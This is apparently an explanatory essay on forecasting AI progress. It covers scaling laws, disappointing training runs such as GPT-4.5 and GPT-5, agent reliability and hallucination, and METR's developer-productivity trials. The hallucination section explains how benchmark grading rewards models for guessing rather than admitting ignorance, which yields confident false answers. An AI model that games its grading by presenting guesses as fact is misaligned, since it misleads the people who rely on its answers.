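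METR's finding that no AI-designed evaluation was useful in 2026 should lower a forecast only slightly, but the same finding in November 2027, from better models with much larger budgets, could lower it a lot. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of a SAR by the end of 2029. The 2026 finding might have been 95% likely if no SAR is coming by then and 80% likely if one is. That likelihood ratio of about 1.2 lowers the forecast to 46%. The 2027 finding might be 60% likely if no SAR is coming by the end of 2029 and 15% likely if one is. Starting again from 50%, that ratio of 4 would lower the forecast to 20%.

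## Reading a disappointing training run

A company may spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model much larger than its last one, only to find it slightly better. Whether this shows that the method has stopped working, as critics often conclude, depends on how much improvement the extra computing power should have brought.

### What scaling laws predict

Developers base their expectations on scaling laws. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the basic finding: a model's prediction error, called its loss, falls predictably as developers increase the model's size, its training data and the computing power they use. For computing power, the simplest version is:

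L = a × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is the computing power, and a and α are constants that researchers fit to smaller runs. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the loss by the same factor, so the law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Many versions add a floor to the loss, because no model can predict text perfectly.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that researchers calculate the loss from the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. They take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 on OpenAI's test data, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), so it typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%. A later model that produced groundbreaking mathematics had a loss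 of about 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of about 47%.

*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the start-up Magic, reports that its models' loss on research papers, measured in bits per byte, fell from 0.527 to 0.463 and then to 0.407 as computing power rose roughly tenfold each time. Each step cut the loss by about 12%. At that rate, halving the loss would take about 260,000 times as much computing power. A model that seems only a little better than the last one, despite using ten times as much computing power, may therefore be what the scaling law predicts.

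Magic's next step cut the loss by only 6%, to 0.383. The curve may have been flattening towards its floor, or something may have been wrong with the largest run, and one data point isn't enough to tell which.

The law also doesn't predict how useful a model will be after reinforcement learning (RL). Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from RL, which also seems to need large increases in computing to keep improving results. In a chart that OpenAI published with o1, 100 times as much RL computing raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 33% to 66%.

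### Four outcomes that people call failure

| What happened | What the company sees | What it should do to a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The run broke the scaling law | Loss well above the fitted curve, and no fault that engineers can find | Move it much later, if other companies see the same |
| The run obeyed the law, but the model is too expensive to sell | Loss on the curve and a very high cost per answer | Move it somewhat later, unless there is a cheaper way to the same ability |
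| Bugs or bad data spoiled the run | Loss above the curve, with a cause that engineers can fix | Add weeks or months for that company |
| The model worked but disappointed inflated hopes | Loss on the curve and poor reviews | Move it later only if it relied on those hopes |

To outsiders, all four can look like a late or unimpressive model. The best-known cases from 2024 and 2025 were hard to classify at the time, and one still is.

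### GPT-4.5 and the reports that preceded it

In late 2024 the press reported that larger pretraining runs were bringing diminishing returns. The explanation in most of these reports was a shortage of good data, according to Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), but the public evidence was also consistent with low returns on good data. The best-known report concerned Orion, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Anyone who lengthened their timeline after the reports and again after the release counted much of the same evidence twice.

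OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) called GPT-4.5 the company's "largest and best model for chat yet". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more cautious, warning that it "won't crush benchmarks" (quoted in *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*). Epoch AI estimates that the final training run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. In a talk quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's chief system architect explains that the company had to spread the work over several clusters because no single one was large enough. GPT-4.5 cost customers 15 times as much as GPT-4o for input and 10 times as much for output.

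An outsider, tmychow, tested whether GPT-4.5 had departed from the scaling law. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* uses eight Llama 3 models of very different sizes to estimate how much benchmark scores rise with pretraining. Meta had released them within eight months, so their training methods were probably similar. GPT-4.5, with about ten times GPT-4's computing power, scored on or above the trend. The test is indirect, since it applies one company's trend to another's model and uses benchmarks instead of loss. Still, it suggests that the run worked but the model was too expensive.

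Companies could also now reach the same performance more cheaply. Reasoning models, which appeared in September 2024, needed only about a tenth of the pretraining, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). In its rough illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training could match an earlier one with $200 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of later training. OpenAI was already struggling against smaller models. Epoch AI's Josh You, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models and saw this as a disaster.

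Better evidence came in November 2026, when OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), reads the chart as showing little improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, whose loss was about level with that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, so its pretraining was well ahead of that of other OpenAI models of its time.

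The press reports were therefore right that OpenAI's pretraining had stopped bringing large gains, but they were a poor basis for forecasting progress. Around the time they appeared, the pace of progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* attributes the speedup to OpenAI alone and finds a similar jump at Anthropic only in late 2025. If large-scale RL gave each company one such jump, a forecaster shouldn't count on another.

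Pretraining then recovered too. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At those rates, loss fell more in the nine months to November than in the previous three years. A LessWrong user offers a mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026): OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed its problems around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, much of the earlier slow progress was due to bugs and other faults.

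The size of the recovery is less certain. Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Broader capability indices show no matching break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use a longer output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

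Even an insider could have misread this curve, because it plots loss against time, while a scaling law relates loss to computing power. In late 2025 the curve showed almost no progress for about three years, except for GPT-4.5. But according to Epoch AI, most leading models by September 2025 had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. A threefold increase should bring less than half the gain of a tenfold one.

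### Behemoth and Grok 3

Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while still training it, and then postponed the release. Epoch AI notes that Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's computing power without clearly beating the best rival models on benchmarks. Those facts are compatible with a scaling law that stopped holding, a training run that went wrong, or a model that cost too much for what it could do. Unlike with GPT-4.5, the public could not test Behemoth or see its price.

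Meta's delay was only weak evidence for longer timelines at the time, because other companies were still improving their models with less computing power. Their progress since then makes an industry-wide limit an unlikely explanation, though it does not show what went wrong.

Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was another large model that seemed little better than much cheaper ones. Redwood Research suggests two explanations that don't require scaling laws to have failed. xAI's algorithms were probably worse than its rivals', and the company seems to have made the model smaller than ideal for that much training, probably to reduce the cost of reinforcement learning and everyday use.

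### GPT-5 and the missing scale-up

GPT-5, released in August 2025, disappointed people who remembered the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford wrote that testers he trusted generally agreed it was an incremental improvement. *Notes and updates on GPT-5* reports that some people pushed their timelines out and a few talked about the end of pretraining. The post, whose author had expected a jump like the one to GPT-4, concludes that a small step did not mean progress had stalled.

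GPT-5's name had encouraged those hopes because OpenAI had trained each earlier whole-number version of GPT with roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. But Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. If so, its results are not evidence that scaling has failed. OpenAI had focused on reinforcement learning on a smaller model, and doing the same with a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more time, experiments and training data than OpenAI had.

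OpenAI's choice was still weak evidence about pretraining, because a company that expected a large return from another giant run would have been more likely to start one. Epoch AI nevertheless predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more computing power than GPT-4.5. The later fall in loss fits that prediction but does not confirm it, because better algorithms also lower the loss. Raschka wants OpenAI's chart redrawn with computing power in place of dates, which would help separate the effect of more computing power from that of better algorithms.

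Epoch AI also warned that RL could not keep growing at its 2025 pace for much more than a year. RL had been a tiny part of the training budget, and once it became a large part, it could grow only as fast as the budget did. Anyone who expected this to slow AI progress by late 2026 would have been wrong so far, perhaps because pretraining improved again in time.

### Greenblatt's update of August 2025

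Ryan Greenblatt had better reasons than most for lengthening his timeline after GPT-5, because he had a specific expectation to check. He had thought that much more RL and some very large training runs could bring the time horizon to eight hours by August. As he explains in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the horizon had instead doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run.

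Progress had therefore been faster than before, but he still moved his forecast later because he had seriously considered that it might be much faster. Several training runs far larger than GPT-4's had not produced a very large jump. The data were also consistent with a one-time gain when OpenAI released o3 in April, followed by a return to roughly the old pace.

He then calculated that if horizons doubled every 170 days, AI would need about four more years to succeed at month-long tasks 80% of the time. Getting there by the start of 2028 would take a doubling every 96 days, and he gave that about a 25% chance. Even then, he expected the step to fully automated research engineering to take substantially more than a year and the step from there to fully automated AI research to take another 3 to 18 months, which made full automation unlikely before 2029.

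He cut his probability of full automation from 25% to 15% by the start of 2029, and from 50% to 45% by the start of 2033. These cuts imply likelihood ratios of about 1.9 and 1.2 in favour of slower progress. The second cut was small partly because a year of progress on or above the trend also gave him more reason to trust the trend.

Greenblatt (2025) based part of his update on GPT-5, which he described in a short post as slightly below trend. A commenter asked whether he was reading too much into one model, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap and not to alarm people. This is a fair objection to that part of the update, but it does not explain why other companies had no large jump either.

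Within months, the evidence favoured faster progress. Greenblatt later put the doubling time for 2025 at about 3.5 months, and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both beat his expectations. Redwood Research reported that by spring 2026 his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 was perhaps 26%, almost the same as at the start of 2025. By then he also expected a large increase in training compute in 2026, mostly for pretraining, with large returns.

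The August update was moderate, so it was easy to reverse. Going from 15% to 26% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2 in favour of fast progress. Someone who had dropped to 2% after GPT-5 would have needed a ratio of about 17 to reach 26%.

He kept some of his reasons for caution. In his experience, AI's taste and judgment were improving much more slowly than its other abilities. He thought pretraining drove most of this improvement in fields with little RL, and that pretraining was advancing two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole.

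Other careful forecasters made a similar mistake. Todd (2026) recalls in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He often forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress followed the new one.

### What would be strong evidence

A training run tests the whole method only if the company greatly increases both pretraining and RL. GPT-4.5 was mainly a test of pretraining, and GPT-5 mainly of RL. The company should also fit its curve to smaller runs before the large one starts, so that it can compare the result with a prediction. If the run falls short, its engineers have to look for faults, and other companies have to find the same shortfall, before the result counts against the method.

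An example with invented numbers shows how much these conditions matter. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) by the end of 2029. Suppose also that the chance that scaling has stopped working is 50% if no SAR will arrive by then and 5% if one will, and that faults spoil one in five large runs in either case.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a SAR by the end of 2029 |
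|---|---|---|
| One company's run falls short, and nobody has checked for faults | 2.5 | 29% |
| One company's run falls short, and careful checks have reduced the chance of a fault to 2% | 7.4 | 12% |
| Runs at three companies fall short, with no checks and unrelated faults | 8.8 | 10% |

Careful checks at one company provide almost as much evidence as unexplained failures at three. The failures would be weaker evidence than the last row shows if the companies shared a flawed technique or the same bad data.

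Outsiders can rarely apply these tests, because they seldom see loss curves. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that publishing the company's losses shows competitors where it stands. His counterpart at Anthropic, Jared Kaplan, responded in December with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and remarked that such data are rare. Loss has fallen over time at both companies, but their figures are hard to compare because each depends on the company's test data and on how its models split text into tokens. Outsiders cannot measure the loss, since the leading companies do not release their pre-RL models.

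Insiders' optimism is weaker evidence about future AI progress than the existing trend. Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale* that steady progress has always depended on a series of advances that each looked like a breakthrough to insiders. A promised jump from more RL is therefore usually part of that trend. He would take it as a bad sign for further progress if researchers had no promising ideas left to try.

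If pretraining did stop improving, progress would probably slow a lot but not stop. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared publicly downloadable models with the same pretraining loss and found that newer ones were still better, with improvement about half as fast as the overall trend (range 35% to 75%). At half the speed, a milestone five years away would take about ten. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, and reinforcement learning might produce smaller and smaller gains if the underlying model never improved.

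## Whether hallucination and unreliability set a ceiling

Many critics of short timelines accept that AI's best results will keep improving, but argue that errors will prevent it from doing long jobs alone. Models present false statements as facts (hallucinations), and they fail at tasks they completed an hour earlier. If such errors set a ceiling on the work AI can take over, a forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) should be much later than one based on the best scores.

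### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one failed step ruins the whole task. Then:

chance of finishing the task = pⁿ

An agent with a 99% success rate on each step finishes a 10-step task 90% of the time, a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied this argument to language models in talks in 2023. A language model writes one token at a time, so if each token has a probability e of making the answer irrecoverably wrong, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix this.

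His version implies that longer answers should be worse, but reasoning models have shown the opposite. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find that letting models reason for longer brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. If one token in 10,000 did permanent damage, a model that wrote 50,000 tokens of reasoning would get the right answer less than 1% of the time, so most wrong tokens must be recoverable. His argument is stronger for actions such as sending a payment, which an agent cannot always undo.

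### The half-life of an agent

Toby Ord applied the same reasoning to METR's time horizons in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumed a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. Its success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

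The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered the difference within the margin of error. The predicted 99% horizon is only about 1/70 of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of one 40-hour week could do only 35-minute tasks with 99% reliability.

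In February 2026, Ord changed his mind after a new analysis fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. With h for the 50% horizon and t for the length of the task, the curve is:

chance of success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, the hazard rate, or chance of failure per minute, is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord explains that he was persuaded of the decline because k was statistically significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a more flexible curve always fits better. The value of k was about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people. On a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon, an agent would succeed 0.1% of the time with a constant hazard rate and 6% of the time with a k of 0.6. A person with the same 50% horizon would succeed 20% of the time.

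A lower k also makes failure more likely on short tasks. With a k of 0.6, the agent with a 40-hour half-life has a 99% horizon of about two minutes. However, METR's curve fits slightly better still, and Ord notes that it gives 99% horizons about 20 times longer. He calls these horizons deeply uncertain.

All these horizons lengthen as models improve. Ord found that k had changed little over the years, while the hazard rate had fallen at every point in a task. On this model, requiring more reliability delays automation but doesn't set a permanent ceiling. The table shows the delay between the 50% horizon reaching a given length and the horizon at a higher reliability standard reaching it, if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months.

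| Success rate required | Delay with a constant hazard rate | Delay if k is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 months | 10 months |
| 90% | 10 months | 16 months |
| 99% | 22 months | 37 months |
| 99.9% | 34 months | 57 months |

At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, each delay would be almost twice as long. A forecaster who assumed 50% success is enough for a job that needs 99% should therefore add years to the date for that job.

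A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *agent economics a botec on feasibility*, derives an economic limit on agents from their half-life. The cost of each success rises exponentially with task length for an agent, but only in proportion to task length for a person. With a constant hazard rate, an agent needs two attempts on average for a task as long as its half-life, and about 1,000 for a task ten times as long. Lower computing prices barely change the task length at which people become cheaper than agents. The post argues that only a longer half-life would help, and that this requires a breakthrough in continual learning (learning on the job), which some people expect in 5 to 20 years.

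The cost calculation is sound if the hazard rate is constant and nobody notices a failure until the end. But if METR's old and new tasks are comparable, the best models' half-life grew about 40-fold in the year and a half after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which makes it hard to argue that further growth requires a distant breakthrough.

### Whether agents repair their mistakes

The main reply to the ceiling argument is that agents can notice and repair their mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps but repairs 90% of its mistakes. Then only 0.1% of steps leave an unrepaired mistake, and the agent's chance of finishing 100 steps without one rises from 37% to 90%.

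METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compares 31 failed runs by an early GPT-4 agent with 32 by a later model. Newer models were markedly better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating actions that had failed, but they still struggled when feedback was unclear.

Models correct their errors best when something outside the model catches them. One invalid step ruins a mathematical proof of any length, yet models have contributed to computer-checked work on the Navier–Stokes problem and the generalised Riemann hypothesis (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). When the proof checker rejects a faulty step, the model can try again, so its errors do not accumulate.

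An agent that misreads the feedback cannot use it in this way. *TuringSpace* (2026) tests models on interactive visual puzzles. On tasks that showed models the results of their actions, misreading the picture still caused 85 of 129 failures. Bengio and colleagues also report that AI still has difficulty recovering from basic errors in longer workflows.

Ord's finding that the hazard rate falls during a task could reflect differences between tasks rather than agents repairing their errors. Suppose every task has a constant hazard rate, high for some tasks and low for others. Agents will fail most of the long tasks with high rates, so their successes on long tasks will come mainly from those with low rates. The hazard rate will then appear to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within each task.

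*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) used repeated runs to separate the two explanations. If the hazard rate is constant within each task, the chance that two runs both succeed should equal the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. Zhao found no clear evidence for any model that the rate falls within tasks. The results suggested a rising rate for all five leading models in METR's older data, and for three of the five models that Zhao could test in the same way in the newer data. When Zhao limited the newer data to tasks that METR had timed with people, the results did not suggest a rising rate for any leading model.

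A rising rate could mean that errors compound, or that the tasks' difficulty for AI grows faster than the time they take a person. Zhao cannot distinguish these explanations without tests of the same task at several lengths, and the whole analysis relies on assumptions that cannot be verified with METR's data.

METR's repeated runs count against the simplest version of the ceiling argument. Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's runs on a task all succeed or all fail more often than they would if errors were independent. Many failures that look like bad luck occur on tasks the agent cannot do, and better models can fix those failures. The data favour a limit that rises as models improve, most slowly where agents get poor feedback.

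### Why models hallucinate

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to pretraining and to how developers grade models. They asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year.

Pretraining would produce hallucinations even if all the training text were true. A model that generated only true statements could also tell true statements from false ones, so generating them is at least as hard as judging them. Some facts can't be judged from patterns. A model can learn spelling rules from many examples, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays.

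Models are most likely to get rare facts wrong. If many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others probably do not appear at all. Kalai and colleagues use the share that appears exactly once to estimate a minimum error rate. If that share is 20%, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks discourage this. They usually give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and declining earns none. If a wrong answer scored minus one, guessing would lose 0.4 points on average, and declining would be the better choice.

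Grading also makes hallucination rates hard to compare. Suppose two models each know 60 of 100 answers. The first guesses on the remaining 40 and gets 5 right, so it scores 65% and gives 35 false answers. The second declines all 40, so it scores 60% and gives none. The first would rank higher in a table of scores. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) describes a real comparison, by Zhou and colleagues, of models from three families. Models trained to follow instructions were right more often, but they also declined fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers, some of which people overlooked.

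### Inevitable errors and useful models

Some researchers argue that hallucination is mathematically inevitable, as the title of *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) suggests. Such proofs depend on their definitions. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in the framework of Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is a statement from the range of documents that the training text comes from. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it has any chance of producing a statement not in Wikipedia, even a true one.

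By that definition, a model that proved a new theorem would be hallucinating, and so would a model that made one false statement in a trillion. The framework also leaves out prompts, so it describes a model that has to produce statements and can't decline a question. A program that looked up answers in a list of checked facts and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would not be very useful.

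Whether hallucination limits AI's usefulness depends on how often it happens, how much harm it does and how easily people can catch it. People also misremember facts, and organisations work around this with records and reviews. But hallucination is still an obstacle. In an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including false statements and the work of checking for them. A measured error rate that stopped falling might be a reason to lengthen a timeline, but a proof that the rate can never be exactly zero is not.

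### What the reliability tests found

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) has the best data on whether reliability improves along with ability. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks, such as web research, from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, and ran each model on each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed data formats and asked the models how confident they were.

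Overall reliability improved only slightly in two years, moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The average hides large differences:

| Aspect of reliability | Trend |
|---|---|
| Same result on repeated runs | Little improvement |
| Coping with failed tools and changed formats | Near the maximum for most models |
| Coping with reworded instructions | Modest gains in the latest models |
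| Stated confidence matches the success rate | Clear improvement |
| Higher confidence on successes than on failures | Better on τ-bench, no clear gain on GAIA |
| Obeying rules, such as charging the right amount | Far fewer violations in the latest models |

Rabanser and colleagues score a model's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs on which it succeeds. A model that fails all five runs scores a perfect 1, while one that succeeds on four of the five scores only 0.36. They chose a measure that does not depend on ability, which suits their purpose. But a model that goes from never solving a task to usually solving it gets a lower score, even though it has become more useful. A flat score therefore does not show that the number of tasks AI can do every time has stopped growing.

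The researchers also acknowledge that two benchmarks, each with a single agent setup, cover few of the tasks agents do in practice. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, came before GPT-6 Astra.

Kelly and colleagues at Google tested newer models on much easier questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Their exam has 136 families of four closely related questions. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that to pass a family, a model must answer each of the four questions correctly on all four attempts. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but passed only 85.8% of families on average.

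The gap is smaller than the ceiling argument predicts. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% right on a single try. If its errors were independent, it would give 16 correct answers in a row only 70% of the time, but it did so for 92.4% of families because its errors were concentrated in the few others. Users can learn to avoid weaknesses of this kind more easily than random slips, although retrying is less likely to fix them.

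The models that did best on other tests were not always the most consistent. Claude Fable 5.2, which ranks with GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of Epoch AI's index, passed 73.7% of families, and the weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6%. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models, but gives no figure for people over 16 answers.

These results probably make everyday reliability look worse than it is. Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had got it wrong in four tries. Pictures also appear in 316 of the 544 questions, and errors of visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers. These errors included misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%), according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI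 reliability*. Longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

Visual counting is the best candidate for a real plateau. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), models' counting accuracy ranged from 4.6% to 27.5% even as their overall accuracy rose. A lasting weakness at counting would matter for TED-AI, which has to do most remote jobs, but much less for an Automated Coder (AC), which works mainly with text.

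Agents also remain unreliable at ordinary office and household work. In a benchmark of 100 such tasks with 53,100 graded runs, GPT-6 Astra did best, and it completed 62.5% (Faisal, 2026, *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks*). *ShellBench* (2026) reports that agents recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment in 40.3% of all attempts at one task about freight bills. Some other failures were less serious than they sound, because in the task where 79.5% of attempts did not keep a child's school pickup covered, an answer that left out the pickup also counted as a failure.

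### What would lengthen a timeline

Unreliability holds back automation most when checking is expensive. Suppose a person can do a task in one hour or check an AI's attempt in c hours, and the AI succeeds with probability p. If the person checks every attempt and redoes the failures, the task takes on average:

hours of human time = c + (1 − p)

If checking takes six minutes, an AI that succeeds 62.5% of the time cuts the person's work from an hour to about 29 minutes. If checking takes an hour, even an almost perfect AI saves no time unless the person stops checking. At 98% reliability, skipping the check makes sense only if an undetected error adds less than 50 hours of work.

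Rabanser and colleagues similarly distinguish assistance from automation. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a good assistant when a person approves its work, but unacceptable when nobody does. Coding assistants spread widely despite their errors because programmers review the code.

Three findings together would be good evidence for longer timelines. The first is that, on tasks where checking an answer takes about as much work as producing it, the share that models solve at least once in several tries keeps rising. The second is that the share they solve every time stays flat over at least three generations of models from more than one company. The third is that the models' stated confidence remains a poor guide to which answers are wrong. If it became a good guide, checking would take less work.

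The trend so far only partly meets this test. GAIA comes closest. Reliability on it barely improved in two years while accuracy rose, and the models' confidence did not become a clearly better guide to which answers were right. Checking can also take a lot of work, since a user who doubts the result of a web search may have to repeat it. But the reliability score does not count the tasks that models solve every time, and the results leave out the newest models. Google's exam covers a single point in time, so it cannot show a trend.

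Evidence from software tasks suggests that unreliability is not setting a ceiling. The 2025 METR paper found that the length of tasks models could complete with 80% reliability doubled about every 204 days, and the length at 50% reliability about every 207. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. METR has no good measurements at 99% reliability, so a plateau at that level could have gone unnoticed.

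For now, unreliability justifies moving the forecast date for TED-AI slightly later. The date for an AC should move less, because software is often easy to test. As an example with invented figures, suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of TED-AI by the end of 2032. Suppose also that the GAIA results are 60% likely if TED-AI won't arrive by then and 45% likely if it will. That likelihood ratio of 1.3 lowers the forecast to about 43%. A forecaster who already allows for slow progress in reliability should make a smaller adjustment.

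## What developer productivity trials say about automating AI research

Researchers use "uplift" to mean the factor by which AI speeds up a person's or a team's work, after counting the time lost to its mistakes. An uplift of 1x means no change. Uplift in AI research matters most to timelines, because faster research brings every later milestone closer. The best-known trial of AI coding tools found an uplift below 1x, meaning the tools slowed the work down, which looks like a good reason to think that automated AI research is a long way off.

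### Sixteen developers and a coin flip

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a METR trial that ran from February to June 2025. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on a large open-source project for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real jobs the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each job, whether the developer could use AI. The 246 jobs took two hours on average. When allowed AI, developers could use any tool, and most chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

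Tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), an uplift of about 0.84x. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

Earlier studies had mostly found gains, but with weaknesses that this trial avoided. One found a 56% speed-up, but its task was to write a very basic web server, which probably resembles a lot of the code in models' training data. Others counted lines of code or submissions, which AI can increase by writing wordier code or splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Becker and colleagues had developers define each job before random assignment, so AI could not change what counted as the work.

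The developers were also free to ignore AI whenever it seemed unhelpful. If they had judged this well, they would have been at least as fast as they were without it. The slowdown therefore implies that they kept using AI on tasks that took longer with it, which fits their belief that it was helping.

To find out why, the researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings and considered 21 possible causes. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other ten. Many of the supported causes are specific to the setting. These developers knew their code very well, which left less for AI to add. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for accepting changes. Lack of practice may also have contributed, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before.

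The result therefore does not carry over easily to people who write new programs or work in unfamiliar code. It also does not carry over directly to AI research, where people often write code to use in only one experiment. Becker and colleagues caution that later models might speed up the same developers on the same projects.

The trial was good evidence that uplift in early 2025 was lower than people thought, but weak evidence about how fast it would grow. A slight slowdown among experts in 2025 is compatible with AI research being automated in either 2028 or 2045, so the likelihood ratio in favor of the later date was probably only a little above 1.

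### Why METR distrusted its next trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the raw estimates in February and warned that they were an unreliable measure of how AI affected developers' productivity.

| Group | Time taken with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84x (0.72x to 0.98x) |
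| Second trial, ten returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22x (0.92x to 1.61x) |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04x (0.92x to 1.18x) |

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them declined to take part, and 30% to 50% told METR they were holding back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI after the coin flip. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

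A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has 100 hours of work, and AI saves 5% of the time on 80 of those hours and 90% on the other 20. AI then cuts the total to 78 hours, a saving of 22%. If the developer keeps the second kind of task out of the trial, METR will measure a saving of only 5%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more of the people who dislike working without AI. Some participants worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken. Others left tasks unfinished when randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. METR thinks the raw figures are probably a lower bound on the real speed-up, and calls its data very weak evidence of how much the speed-up has grown.

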